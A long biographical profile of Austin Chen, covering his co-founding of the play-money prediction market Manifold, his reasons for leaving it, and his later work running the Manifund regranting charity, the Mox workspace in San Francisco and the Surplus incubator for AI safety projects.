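# Austin Chen: from software engineer to co-founder of Manifold and Manifund

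## From Google to founding and leaving Manifold Markets

Austin Chen is a software engineer in San Francisco who runs Manifund, a charity that moves donations to AI safety and other causes. He also runs Surplus, an incubator for software projects in AI safety and related fields. Earlier, he co-founded Manifold, a company whose website lets anyone open a betting market on almost any question. He left Manifold in April 2024.

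Most of this work has taken place in or around effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Some members try to earn a lot of money to give away, and many regard advanced AI as one of the largest dangers the world faces.

In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen. Stephen Grugett, one of Chen's co-founders, explained the mechanism to the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu in March 2024. A share in "yes" pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 50 cents implies odds of around 50%. Somebody who knows better than the crowd can profit by trading, and the trade moves the price towards that person's estimate.

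The FTX Future Fund, a grant programme paid for by the crypto exchange FTX, put money into Manifold and much else in Chen's life. It ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

### Early jobs and effective altruism

Chen spent a couple of years at Google, then moved to Streamlit, which he described as a Series B startup (one that has raised its second large round of venture capital), and then started Manifold. He has said he thrived on each move to a younger company. He also built things on the side, and by mid-2022 he counted between five and ten projects and startups of his own.

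At Google, Chen noticed that tech workers' salaries could vary widely depending on how well they negotiated, and that recruiters knew the going rates while employees mostly did not. He had benefited from learning the rates himself, partly through levels.fyi, a site where tech workers post what they earn. He later published everyone's salary at Manifold.

Chen came to EA through a retreat. Chen and Carol (2026) write in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that the Future Fund paid for it, and they connect it with a programme called the FTX EA Fellowships. He already wanted to give away a fortune when he started the company. In *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, he wrote that his plan in December 2021 was roughly to build the next "FAANG" (the old acronym for Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google), get rich and give it all to charity. His idols were founders like Bill Gates and Sam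 Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX. He has kept some of his regard for Bankman-Fried since the fraud conviction. In the podcast episode *Austin Chen on Winning and SBF*, he argued that people had unwisely demonised Bankman-Fried, who should go free and get back to work, but he persuaded neither of his hosts.

A plan like that needs an enormous company. Manifold was a pleasant, useful website with a loyal following, but it was not big enough for the plan. This partly explains why Chen later left.

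### Founding Manifold

In late November 2021, Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett began work on a prediction market site they first called Mantic Markets. The Grugetts had already built one startup, a subscription group-chat app for online creators. The three had a working version of the new site within three weeks, Chen recalled in *Reflections on Manifold 7 months in* (2022). In the launch post, James Grugett said that the team had pitched the idea "without having any previous background in prediction markets" and had somehow won a grant.

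Manifold was built on the idea that the person who asks a question should also decide the answer. Existing sites had a small staff who chose the questions and worded them precisely to prevent disputes over the outcome. On Manifold, a user could open a market on whether a date would go well, let strangers bet on it, and decide the result after the date. Grugett acknowledged in his post that the creator might cheat or might just see things differently from the traders, who would have no recourse. But the design allowed a wider range of questions, including ones like "Will I enjoy moving to Miami?", which has no objective answer and which no staffed exchange would accept. He also argued that even when the facts are clear, having one named judge is simpler than having a rulebook.

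James Grugett later wrote that everyone they told about the idea at first thought it was crazy, including partners at the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The exception was Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs its small grants programme, ACX Grants. In December 2021 he gave the Grugetts and Chen $20,000 "for a new prediction market", according to Scene Wiki's *James Grugett*, and he sent his readers to the prototype. Stephen Grugett told Hsu that the grant turned the project into a business.

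The other big choice was play money. Users bet in mana, which they receive when they sign up and can also buy. Grugett told Hsu that the main reason was legal, because a site that took real bets could count as something close to a casino in the United States. He added that play money let the site host silly questions that no regulator would approve, and that it attracted people who dislike gambling. Users still bought over $100,000 worth of mana by March 2024, though most of that came from a few heavy buyers. Chen wrote in 2022 that "why would people pay for internet points?" was one of the things he had been most wrong about.

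The evidence on whether play-money prices are trustworthy is mixed. Grugett said that Manifold beat the real-money markets on the 2022 midterm elections, but noted that this was only one election, in which the real-money traders happened to lean Republican. A critical post on the EA Forum, *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, reported that in a forecasting contest on Alexander's blog Manifold did worse than a simple average of predictions from the same number of people. That is a poor result for a market, since a simple average is easy to compute. The post also found that Manifold's prices leaned towards "yes", and put its revenue from mana at under $10,000 a month, too little to pay the staff.

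Donors and investors connected with EA covered the gap. According to published totals, the Future Fund provided $1.5 million, which may include about $500,000 for a separate charity. Manifold set up that charity so users could turn mana into donations, and it later became Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that backs work on the long-term future, gave over $340,000. In his 2022 review, Chen listed fundraising under the heading of luck. He and the Grugetts paid themselves $80,000 to $100,000 a year to make the money last.

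### Working in public

Chen's most visible influence on the company was its openness, which he says he pushed for from very early on. Manifold published its source code, usage figures, design documents, daily meeting notes and salaries, and anyone could book a call with him. He had seen small software firms build an audience this way and had come to like them himself, and he thought openness would also help a consumer site that needed attention. It also helped with hiring. The first employee, an engineer named Ian, showed up on the company's Discord chat server, liked how the founders talked to users, and joined the company.

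Chen admitted in 2022 that Discord took up time and that keeping everything legible to outsiders might slow the work. Sensitive conversations still took place in private. He has said that perhaps five devoted users read the daily notes, which makes this openness look less daring. He also doubts that anyone knows whether it would work in a company of 50.

Chen also tried out job candidates. *Postmortem trying out for Manifold Markets*, written by one candidate, describes a video call in which the candidate and Chen chose a feature to build more or less on the spot. It would let markets resolve by some mechanism other than the creator's decision. The candidate worked on it in spare hours for a few weeks before they agreed to part. Someone on the core team then took over the feature, and the team scrapped it a week later. Manifold typically built and discarded things this quickly, which had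 advantages and drawbacks. Chen's 2022 review lists mottoes for this approach, including that a founder who is not embarrassed by the first version has launched too late.

The same review gave Manifold 7 out of 10 for polish, the same as Facebook and two points more than Metaculus, a rival forecasting site. It was more critical of the results. Usage had barely grown, and nobody was saying that a Manifold market had changed their life. The founders themselves did not use markets for important decisions such as hiring, which Chen called "a pretty big failing". He made almost the same complaint in his resignation.

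### Four reasons for leaving

Chen left Manifold on 2 April 2024, giving up his executive role and unvested shares but staying on as an informal adviser. He announced his departure through a Manifold market, "Will I regret leaving Manifold?", which would resolve in two years according to how he felt. In an accompanying statement, he gave four reasons.

Chen's first reason for leaving was that Manifold had already done what it set out to do, which was to let anyone create a prediction market. The team now spent its time adjusting the sign-up process and the feed for small gains, while Chen likes inventing things from nothing and expected to do less of that. The users had also changed, with fewer "weird mechanism geeks" and more of a kind of speculation he did not enjoy.

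Chen was wrong that the company would only tinker. Within six weeks of his exit, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported that Manifold was changing its whole model. Real-money betting began in September 2024 through a second currency called sweepcash and ended on 28 March 2025, according to *Manifold (prediction market)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In an update to Manifold's investors, Stephen Grugett explained that sweepstakes had been a tested legal route around the federal ban on election and sports markets, but those barriers fell under the Trump administration, and licensed exchanges like Kalshi were better placed to profit. Fewer people used sweepcash than he had hoped, and it confused those who didn't. The staff had shrunk to three people, from eight full-time and three part-time a year before. Chen had not predicted the attempt at real-money betting, but its failure makes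 his sense that the product had reached its natural level look more plausible.

His next reason for leaving was the company's goals. For about a year the priorities had been to raise the number of daily users and to reach a Series A, the first large round of venture capital. He accepted that a business needs these goals but found them "deeply uninspiring", and he was uneasy when the work succeeded by getting people hooked. In an update to investors, probably from 2023, Manifold celebrated a new sign-up flow that showed people markets on topics they had picked. It raised the share of new users who placed a bet from about 40% to about 70%. That is a real improvement, but it is easy to see why someone with grander ambitions would not want to spend years on the next one. The site was also a long way from being the next Google. Grugett told Hsu in March 2024 that it had around 10,000 active users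 a month.

The company eventually adopted a view close to Chen's on this point. In a 2025 update, Grugett wrote that Manifold would stop seeking a broad audience and focus on attracting people in technology and finance. It would run a job board and sponsored forecasting tournaments, and stop treating its users as "just another group of speculators to monetize". It is hard to tell how much of this change came from conviction, since the company's other way of making money had just failed.

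The third reason is the most fundamental, because it concerns prediction markets themselves rather than the company. Chen had become interested in them through futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that organisations should use prediction markets to choose their policies. After two years he thought the tool was too weak. A yes-or-no market produces only one number. Founders considering a job candidate might open a market on whether the person will still be there in a year, but they couldn't learn from a price of 70% what the person is good at, whom they will clash with, or what to change so that they stay. Wording the question well takes work and removes most of what made it interesting. He concluded that Manifold was "a fun game to bet on the news".

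This complaint is not limited to yes-or-no questions. Manifold had markets with free-text and numeric answers as early as 2022 and shipped a new numeric version in early 2025, but richer formats do not reduce the work of asking questions. The founders also had every incentive to make markets work for their own decisions and still failed to, which is better evidence than any argument about bits of information.

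Stephen Grugett's next step fits this too. In March 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that he and Ian Philips, also of Manifold, had announced MNX, a crypto-based exchange for futures contracts tied to AI. Alexander asked why he was starting something new when Manifold was a great site. The answer was that customers would use MNX to hedge against events, whether or not anyone learned anything from the price. The same post quotes Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on why it is hard to make a business of selling information when one customer pays for a forecast and everyone else can read it free. Buterin also worried that prediction markets were sliding into sports bets and short-term crypto bets. In his resignation two years earlier, Chen had compared his own disappointment to what he imagined Buterin felt about gamblers in crypto.

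The last reason was AI. ChatGPT had appeared less than a year after Manifold began, and Chen's most talented friends were changing jobs because of it, but the company carried on as before. He expected AI systems to eventually do most of the betting and forecasting. He also thought that chasing the scale of Reddit or Twitter was "fighting the last war", because a social site needs many years to build an audience and there were not that many normal years left.

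His co-founders acted on much the same belief. James Grugett started Codebuff, which Y Combinator lists as a coding agent that edits a customer's software and runs commands in the terminal. MNX, which raised $6.4 million in early funding according to Digital Today, is entirely a bet on AI. Chen wrote in 2026 that all three founders had left Manifold, but the site is still running.

The weak spot in his case is that he gave up on prediction markets as a route to a giant company shortly before they became one. Alexander credits Polymarket, the first crypto exchange to make such markets workable, with making $10 billion, and Kalshi has grown large as well. Both use real money and earn much of their revenue from the kind of betting Chen disliked, so he may not have wanted that kind of success. But his 2021 plan was to get rich and give the money away, and that plan didn't depend on where the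 money came from. His two years ran out in April 2026, and it is unclear how he resolved the market.

### Manifest

One Manifold project he kept was Manifest, a forecasting festival that the company first held in Berkeley, California, in September 2023. When he resigned, he promised the 2024 festival would go ahead, and he was already recruiting for it. Seliger (2024), in *Manifest, the Manifold Markets nerd festival*, says he heard of the event through an email from Chen that March. He travelled from Arizona with his wife for what was almost their first outing for pleasure in a year of cancer treatment. The festival has run every year since, and guests have included Hanson, Alexander, the election forecaster Nate Silver, and the heads of both Polymarket and Kalshi.

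The Manifest conference has also brought Chen one of his longer-running arguments. In 2023 the organisers invited Richard Hanania, an early market creator on Manifold and a political commentator whose writing on race has drawn heavy criticism, to speak. Another speaker withdrew over the invitation. On 1 September the organisers published a reply online, *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023). They wrote that diversity in forecasting was "incredibly important" to them, quoted a woman who had found Manifold's community friendly, and said that they knew of the controversy and had not made the decision lightly. The woman's comment is relevant to whether women feel welcome on the site, but it does little to answer objections to Hanania's writing about race.

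The dispute grew after the 2024 festival, when a series of EA Forum posts debated the choice of speakers and Chen joined in. One Black attendee wrote that they had nearly stayed away because of Hanania, and had then walked past a conversation in which someone asked him why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains". The same attendee had raised objections with another guest who ran a similar Twitter account, and had found him receptive. The attendee preferred a culture that allowed such conversations, but still felt uncomfortable belonging to the group being discussed.

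## Starting Manifund and moving money to AI safety

Manifund, whose legal name is Manifold for Charity, began as the charity that let Manifold's traders turn their mana into donations to recipients they chose. Around April 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave the charity $500,000 for this. The Future Fund separately invested $1 million in Manifold. The two sums add up to the $1.5 million in published totals.

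Chen has written that the programme ran for about two years and gave away most of the money. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, received the most, about $61,000. About $38,000 went to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, and about $27,000 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. By July 2023, more than a year in, the programme had spent only about $120,000. FTX's bankruptcy estate has since demanded the grant back.

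The charity was a side project for most of its first year. A request from Scott Alexander to Chen then gave it a purpose of its own.

### Impact markets

After his first round of ACX Grants, Alexander wanted to try other ways of choosing projects. Chen guesses that Alexander hated picking winners and hoped to avoid it. Both men liked the idea of an impact market, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin had proposed.

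Suppose a programmer needs $10,000 to build a forecasting tool. She divides the project into shares and sells half of them to an investor for $10,000, which values the project at $20,000. A year after she builds the tool, a charitable funder decides it was worth $40,000 and buys all the shares at that price. The investor and the programmer each get $20,000. If the tool turns out to be useless, the funder pays nothing and the investor loses $10,000. The funder pays only for successes, while investors have to predict which projects will succeed and make money if they predict well.

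Around February 2023, Alexander asked Manifold to set up a market like this for a round of small grants to forecasting projects. Manifold's engineers were busy, so Chen brought in Rachel Weinberg, a programmer who was then his girlfriend, and the two built the first site in under two weeks. After investors put in their money, Chen and Weinberg had almost nothing to do for six months, because the grantees had to finish their work before anyone could judge it.

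More trials followed, and Manifund (2024) reported on them candidly. The largest was part of ACX Grants 2024. Alexander and his judges gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects. The projects they turned down could try the impact market, where investors put about $50,000 into 12 of them. Five funders agreed to pay for successes the following year, with the investors' share going to charities the investors chose. The market was at a disadvantage because the obviously good projects had already been funded, but it also had few investors. Halfway through, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave each $500 of a donor's money to invest. Most enjoyed it and they left thoughtful comments, but some found the auction and the valuations extremely confusing, and others disliked having to think about profit.

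Another trial paid $16,000 to 12 projects that people had built for Manifold's community. Evaluators offered to buy shares in the projects every month instead of once at the end. No creator accepted an offer before the final round, because the early offers covered only the work done so far. Evaluation took a long time and wasn't "that fun". Fewer of Manifold's staff took part each month, and the last evaluations came a month late. The best projects had raised nothing up front, so an ordinary prize would have worked as well. An essay contest with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, attracted no investors.

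Manifund concluded that it had yet to find a case in which certificates (the shares in a project) led to better funding decisions, which was their purpose. Ozzie Gooen, who had worked on grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, had told Chen in 2023 that ordinary grantmaking seemed much better. Chen replied that he was still bullish on certificates, especially if someone set up a large yearly prize for AI safety. Gooen was right about small rounds, but the trials don't settle the argument because none of them had a prize like that.

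Chen now says much the same about small rounds. In 2026 he proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference where Christiano and Alexander both spoke, and nobody signed up. He still calls impact markets "the best system we know of to coordinate philanthropy at scale", because markets in the tech industry already direct trillions of dollars as no central planner could. But he thinks they aren't worth the complication at small scale, because few people have the judgement of a good early investor and the time of those who do is expensive.

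He also thinks founders can get many of the benefits by starting a company instead of a nonprofit. A small funder buys shares in the company. Later, a large funder pays the company a prize, buys its work, or invests at a higher price so that the early backers can cash out. Company law already settles who owns what, so nobody has to invent a new kind of certificate. But ordinary shares reward profit, and a company that does a lot of good may have no paying customers. The plan works only if the large funder pays. Chen admits that much of the best AI safety work already happens inside nonprofits. For those, Manifund intends to run demonstrations with pretend dollars, publishing its estimates of what various projects were worth in the hope that donors come to trust the estimates.

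### Regranting

During the long wait in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just come from the FTX Future Fund, asked whether Manifund would run a similar regranting programme. He thought regranting was the best thing the Future Fund had invented, and Chen agreed. Aschenbrenner introduced a donor who gave $1.5 million anonymously. Smaller grants brought the total Manifund could give away to about $2 million, compared with the roughly $100 million the Future Fund had distributed in six months.

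Manifund divides a donor's money among regrantors. At launch there were 14, with budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000 each. The donor nominated the people with the largest budgets, and Manifund's team chose those with $50,000. A regrantor approaches a promising project, or picks one from the applications that anyone can post on the site, and decides alone how much to give. The regrantor then writes a public explanation. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission, which excludes donations to political campaigns, for example. The money goes into an account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. Anyone can see who gave the money, who received it, the amount and the reason for the grant.

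The argument for regranting is that an AI researcher with a budget will know of a few good people whom full-time grantmakers at a foundation have never heard of. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. Manifund (2025) compares the skill of choosing grants to investing in very young companies, and looks for regrantors who have been "early and right" before. The weakness is that people mostly fund those they know. Chen conceded in 2023 that the first group was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric" and asked for applicants from elsewhere.

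Chen and Weinberg had each taken a $50,000 regranting budget, which drew a sharper complaint. An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum wrote that it looked close to corrupt for the founder's girlfriend, who was young and had no grantmaking record, to give away that much. Chen replied that they had married the month before, that he had consulted Alexander and the charity's advisers before hiring her, and that the budgets let them both test their own product. Weinberg agreed that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker and said she had at first told Chen no. But making real grants had already led her to fix many small faults in the site.

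Others suggested that $10,000 would have taught them just as much. Chen disagreed, because that pays for a month or two of somebody's salary, or about one grant. His own later giving undercuts this answer. Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, lists about 30 grants by Chen in the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026. None is larger than $10,000, and several are for $500 or less.

Gooen raised two other doubts at the launch. One was that regrantors might not spend their budgets. Chen said this was among his top worries, because the first few weeks had gone slower than he expected. That fear has mostly not come true. Regrantors spent $2.0 million of $2.1 million in the 2025 cycle, according to the dashboard.

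The other was privacy. Gooen thought that some details should eventually be visible only to donors, such as those of a grant for medical expenses. Chen replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private, except for things like instructions for making bombs. He said openness had been very good for Manifold and he was copying it, though he put the chance of changing course within a year at perhaps 30%. Another commenter pointed out that openness exposes some applicants more than others. Someone named John Smith can apply for help and stay hard to find, while a grant to someone with a rare name will come up whenever people search for them. Manifund recommended that sensitive projects apply to other funders, which protects these applicants but excludes them from Manifund.

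### The grant to Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, launched in May 2023 with eight people. It soon posted a proposal on Manifund to expand its work, requesting money for three positions that no other funder had covered.

Chen and other readers asked in the comments whether Apollo Research really needed the money. After getting permission from its main backers, Apollo disclosed that it had about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others, enough to pay its existing team for roughly a year. It added that several funders had held back because each expected somebody else to fill the gap. Some readers worried that Apollo would grow too fast. It answered that it could always pause hiring but could not hire quickly when it needed to, since a hiring round takes about three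 months. It also responded to the worry that its research might speed up AI development, saying that it trained no models of its own and was careful about what it published.

The regrantors Tristan Hume, Marcus Abramovitch and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, then agreed to fund Apollo together. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* printed Hume's reasons. He had met two of the founders, Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, and their earlier work had contributed to Anthropic's research on what goes on inside its models. He thought a small outside group could test models usefully without much computing power. Apollo could also hire people who would struggle to get an American visa, because it was in London.

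The newsletter announced the grant within about a month of the programme's launch. Manifund's ledger lists gifts of $200,000, $100,000, $9,999 and $250, followed by a single withdrawal of $310,249. Later payments brought the total to $339,409.

Since then, according to Manifund, Apollo has built the first practical tests for scheming (an AI model hiding its real aims from the people who run it), worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, and grown to about 40 people. Hobbhahn has become a regrantor himself.

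It is hard to give Manifund much of the credit for Apollo. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 that June, and Open Philanthropy later gave another $2,178,700. Apollo would very probably have existed without Manifund, but with fewer staff in its first year. Manifund calls its own grant to Apollo less exciting than some others for this reason.

Its favourite example is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023 to get started. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats this like a startup investment. It credits Timaeus with a fifth of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that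 by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, Manifund's $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than all of its regranting up to then.

The early backers clearly saw promise, but this figure counts money raised, which is weak evidence of whether anyone is safer. It also depends on treating a larger funder's decision as proof of value, and the one-fifth share is a guess.

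Chen's own best grant may be a much smaller one. In July 2023 he gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, then a proposal for a game about AI safety. The grant was the project's first funding. Neuronpedia dropped the game and built free tools for looking inside AI models. Manifund says researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use the tools.

### How much money Manifund moves

Regranting has stayed about the same size since it began. After $2 million in 2023, Manifund budgeted around $1.6 million for six regrantors in 2024, and 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. By mid-2026 the total was $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, according to the dashboard.

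The site as a whole has moved more than that, because other funders use Manifund to handle paperwork and payments. By September 2026 it had moved almost $20 million to nearly 500 projects. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts its AI safety giving at $6 million in 2025 and forecasts $8 million for 2026. Of the 2025 total, $1.75 million came through the account of an outside fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

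Most regranting money goes to AI safety. In the 2025 cycle, the eight largest projects, all at least partly about AI, received a little over half of the money. Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received the most, $365,000 from five regrantors. Grants outside AI safety tend to be small, such as the $5,000 Chen gave towards making more people eligible to donate organs.

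Manifund asks donors to add 5% to their donations to pay for its operations. Chen has described this fee as its main source of income and says that Coefficient Giving has never given Manifund a grant. On $6 million a year in donations, 5% comes to $300,000, a small sum for running an organization in San Francisco.

### Chen on how philanthropy should work

Chen's views on giving mostly come from the tech industry. He told Gooen in 2023 that EA should become more like the startup world, which he thought was much better at getting things done. Gooen replied that startups can justify their spending because a few grow enormous, and that charities rarely can. This is a real difference, and Chen's wish to turn more AI safety projects into companies looks like one way around it.

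Chen's firmest view is that the public should be able to trace money to the person who gave it. In 2026 he wrote that if a project does enormous harm, people need to know who paid for it, and that anonymous giving could become dangerous if it spread. Manifund publishes every regrant but has not named the donors who fund its AI safety regranting, a compromise Chen says he is still unhappy about.

Openness has brought in money. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?* gives the example of a review of AI safety research in 2024, which started with an $8,000 regrant. Chen mentioned it on the EA Forum, and Coefficient Giving then paid for the rest.

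He also wants public estimates of what AI safety money buys. GiveWell published its reasoning and spreadsheets from the start, so that readers could change the assumptions, and Chen would like something similar for AI safety. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, published in Manifund's newsletter, was a first attempt. Chen wrote the introduction and Abramovitch did most of the analysis.

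The method estimates the minutes people spent watching a channel by multiplying views by video length and by the share of the video a typical viewer watches. It then multiplies these minutes by scores for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how much the evaluator agrees with that message. Dividing by the cost gives "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar. Good channels scored about 150 to 300. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, before adjusting for quality.

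One video maker objected in the comments that the spreadsheet put his viewing figures ten times too low and his costs three times too high. His own numbers raised his score from 18 to 389, which moved him from far below the good channels to above them. He also said that he had warned Abramovitch about missing data and offered to help, but that Abramovitch had refused to delay. An error of that size could have lost someone a grant. He could correct it because the spreadsheet was public, which is Chen's argument for publishing, but checking first would have been better. The three scores are a deeper problem, since each is a matter of opinion and the audience score alone can normally vary from 0.1 to 100.

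Chen has said he would like to do more of this but that people who can do it well are scarce. So he wishes Coefficient Giving would publish its internal analyses of grants above $10 million. He expects its staff already spend a fair amount of time on rough calculations for these grants, and he thinks even rough analyses would be far better than nothing. *GiveWell for AI safety*, an essay on whether Manifund could fill the gap, notes that strategy or staffing can make it hard for a large funder to be this open. For instance, an honest analysis might include doubts about a grantee's leader or reveal a plan to influence a government. Coefficient Giving keeps a public database of its grants, but the bulletin found that the $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant, was missing.

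Chen wrote in 2026 that he works on Manifund because AI safety funding is "way too centralized". The bulletin's figures for 2025 support this. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million that year, roughly 70% of the money listed and nearly 70 times as much as Manifund. The figures also suggest that funding is becoming less centralized without much help from Manifund. Coefficient Giving's giving should more than double to $1 billion in 2026, but its share is expected to fall to a little over half because other large funders are growing faster.

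## Running Manifund, Mox and the Surplus incubator

Chen co-founded Manifund and is its chief executive. In late November 2026 the team page on Manifund's website listed one other person, Caroline Ellison, who does research and operations. It also listed Manifund's other projects: Mox, a workspace and events venue in San Francisco; Surplus, the software incubator; and Frame, a fellowship for people who make videos about AI. Mox had its own staff of five in early 2026.

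### Work at Manifund

The team is so small that Chen has many jobs. Manifund has advertised for a generalist who would process grants and investments of $500 to $500,000, organise the annual tax return, meet donors, start new programmes and work on the website's code. It also wanted a chief of staff who could take over Chen's projects at short notice.

Part of Chen's work is helping other people give money away. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* describes how Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, asked Chen for help with the logistics of small grants and launched a programme the same day he sent over the plan. By July 2026 Gao had made ten grants of $10,000. Chen also applies for money. In a recent round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he handled applications for Manifund, Mox and other projects that wanted Manifund to receive grants on their behalf. He called it the most complicated application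 process he had ever seen.

Many of the proposals on Manifund's own site are poor and written by AI. The site now flags and filters them with Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. Chen says this has helped on balance, but he has seen how it could mislead. He was put off at first by a Chinese-speaking student's AI-written proposal, but gave the student a small grant after a longer exchange. He has disclosed that he personally invested $10,000 in Pangram.

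In one of his latest grants, Chen recommended $1,500, on top of an earlier $100, for Rachel Shu's attempt to set up a company run by AI. He wrote on Manifund that he had become much more interested in corporations that AI systems run and own. He was waiting to see whether Delaware would pass a law on them, which traders on Kalshi thought unlikely before July 2027, and in the meantime he wanted people to try setting them up under existing law. He was less interested than Shu in demonstrating frightening capabilities and more interested in whether such a company could make a profit in the real world. He disclosed that Shu used to direct Mox and had been his housemate for a time. She has since moved to Sparrow, a new effort to build an AI safety hub in Washington. The grant is small and he fully disclosed the relationship, but it is another case of a regrantor funding someone he knows.

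Chen has been frank about misjudging projects. In *Austin's Scores*, he looked back on a round of small forecasting projects in which three produced almost all the value. He had thought one of them, OPTIC, very promising, but he had dismissed the other two. He found Manifolio too geeky, and thought the Base Rate Times looked like a scam or at least too grandiose. He doubted that the investors in that round, himself included, were much good at picking winners. Three projects are too few to judge anyone by, but a record like this suits the small first grants he mostly makes now better than large bets.

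### Mox

Chen opened Mox because nobody else would start an AI safety hub in San Francisco. In his 2025 fundraising appeal, he wrote that he used to wonder, often while stuck in traffic on the Bay Bridge, why the hubs were all in Berkeley when so much important AI work happens in San Francisco. When he asked the people who ran those hubs, they agreed that San Francisco should have one but hoped somebody else would start it.

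Mox opened in February 2025 on two floors of a building on Mission Street, with furniture from the previous tenant, another shared workspace. Chen meant it for small EA organisations, AI safety researchers and startup founders, and as a "weekend office" for people from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. After six weeks it had about 40 members, who together paid $8,000 a month.

The appeal set out two budgets. The smaller was $1.6 million for the first year, with $200,000 for setup and $120,000 a month for running costs. About $40,000 of the monthly cost was for a full-time team of three, and the rest was for rent, utilities, supplies and food. It would serve around 150 members. The larger budget, $3.6 million, would pay for all four floors, a team of six, 350 members and housing for about 100 people. Chen guessed that donors and investors would cover 20% to 50% of the costs.

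He also listed good reasons the project might fail. As far as he could tell, coworking spaces are bad businesses that mostly benefit their tenants, and he was "somewhat allergic" to charging more. Several similar places had closed or were struggling. Sharing an office might hurt people's focus and encourage groupthink, and Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham refused to offer shared offices to its startups. Most of the interesting work in the city might also be happening inside the AI labs.

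Chen asked donors to treat their gifts as impact certificates, valuing the six-week-old venue at $8 million. One of his comparisons was Constellation, a Berkeley hub that had received $20 million from Open Philanthropy. He reasoned that investors who put in that much would typically get 10% to 20% of a company, which would make Constellation worth $100 million to $200 million. The comparison is weak because Open Philanthropy was making a grant, not buying a share. Chen did warn donors that their money might turn out to be an ordinary donation.

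Mox raised about $550,000 in 2025, far below either budget, but it still grew. According to Mox, after a year it had 183 members, 15 private offices and all four floors, and had hosted 377 events. These included a question session with Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety law SB 53. Visiting programmes included a fellowship for 30 people working on AI tools for human reasoning and two batches of an accelerator for AI safety startups. On a typical day, 50 to 80 people worked in the building, which had room for more than 300 desks.

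Revenue was about $100,000 a month and expenses about $130,000. *An incubator & community space in SF*, Mox's appeal for 2026, puts the first year's spending at an annual rate of $1.2 million, less than the smaller budget. That figure makes spending look slightly too low, since $130,000 a month comes to nearly $1.6 million a year. Still, Chen had budgeted $120,000 a month for two floors, and Mox was running four for not much more. The new appeal reached its main target of $450,000 in March 2026, and Mox expected to cover its own costs by the end of the year.

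### What Mox should specialise in

Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI models can do, commented on the 2026 appeal and disclosed that he lived with Chen and Shu. He said Mox was the only option in San Francisco but did little of the obvious work, such as hosting happy hours for staff from the big AI companies. He expected Constellation to become the main hub if it opened an office in the city. Chen agreed, explaining that Mox spent a lot of its time trying to earn enough to cover its bills, for example by renting offices to tech startups. He also had no candidate for the hire he most wanted, someone who knew the people in and around the labs.

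In a planning note, the Mox team was still deciding what the space was for. Mox could introduce lab employees to safety researchers, support an independent counterweight to the labs, train newcomers, or help start new fields such as the welfare of AI systems. The team wondered how much Mox offered that a WeWork didn't, and admitted that it was doing a poor job as a night and weekend space for lab employees, one of its original purposes. The building is large and fairly cheap, but in a run-down area and too far to walk from many labs. Chen has added that it is relatively easy to get 100 people in San Francisco to come to a talk, but much harder to get the 100 who matter most.

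Mox currently serves both frontier labs and their opponents. Chen says it has rented rooms to the labs for team retreats and has repeatedly let activists make signs there for free before protests. The labs' payments help cover the activists' space. He thinks much of the labs' work is valuable, and he is happy for someone else to open a venue that turns them away. The arrangement is practical, but it would be awkward for a venue that needs the labs' money to become a counterweight to them.

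### Surplus

Chen had already suggested in the 2025 appeal that Mox might run its own accelerator and make money from shares in the startups. Austin Chen (2026), in *Surplus*, announced one on 12 June. It was looking for about ten founders in three areas:

- AI tools that help people reason and work together, such as fact-checking, forecasting and settling disputes.
- Public-facing websites that explain important ideas, such as *AI 2027*, a much-read scenario of how AI might develop.
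- Shared infrastructure for EA and AI safety, such as job boards, funding platforms and research journals.

Each startup gets $100,000, a desk at Mox, weekly mentoring and dinners with experienced founders. According to Surplus, the money comes as a SAFE, a contract that turns into shares when the company next raises money, with a valuation cap of $2 million. Surplus would therefore get at least 5% of the company at that point. The programme was to run from 27 July to 16 October and end with a demo day for investors and charitable funders.

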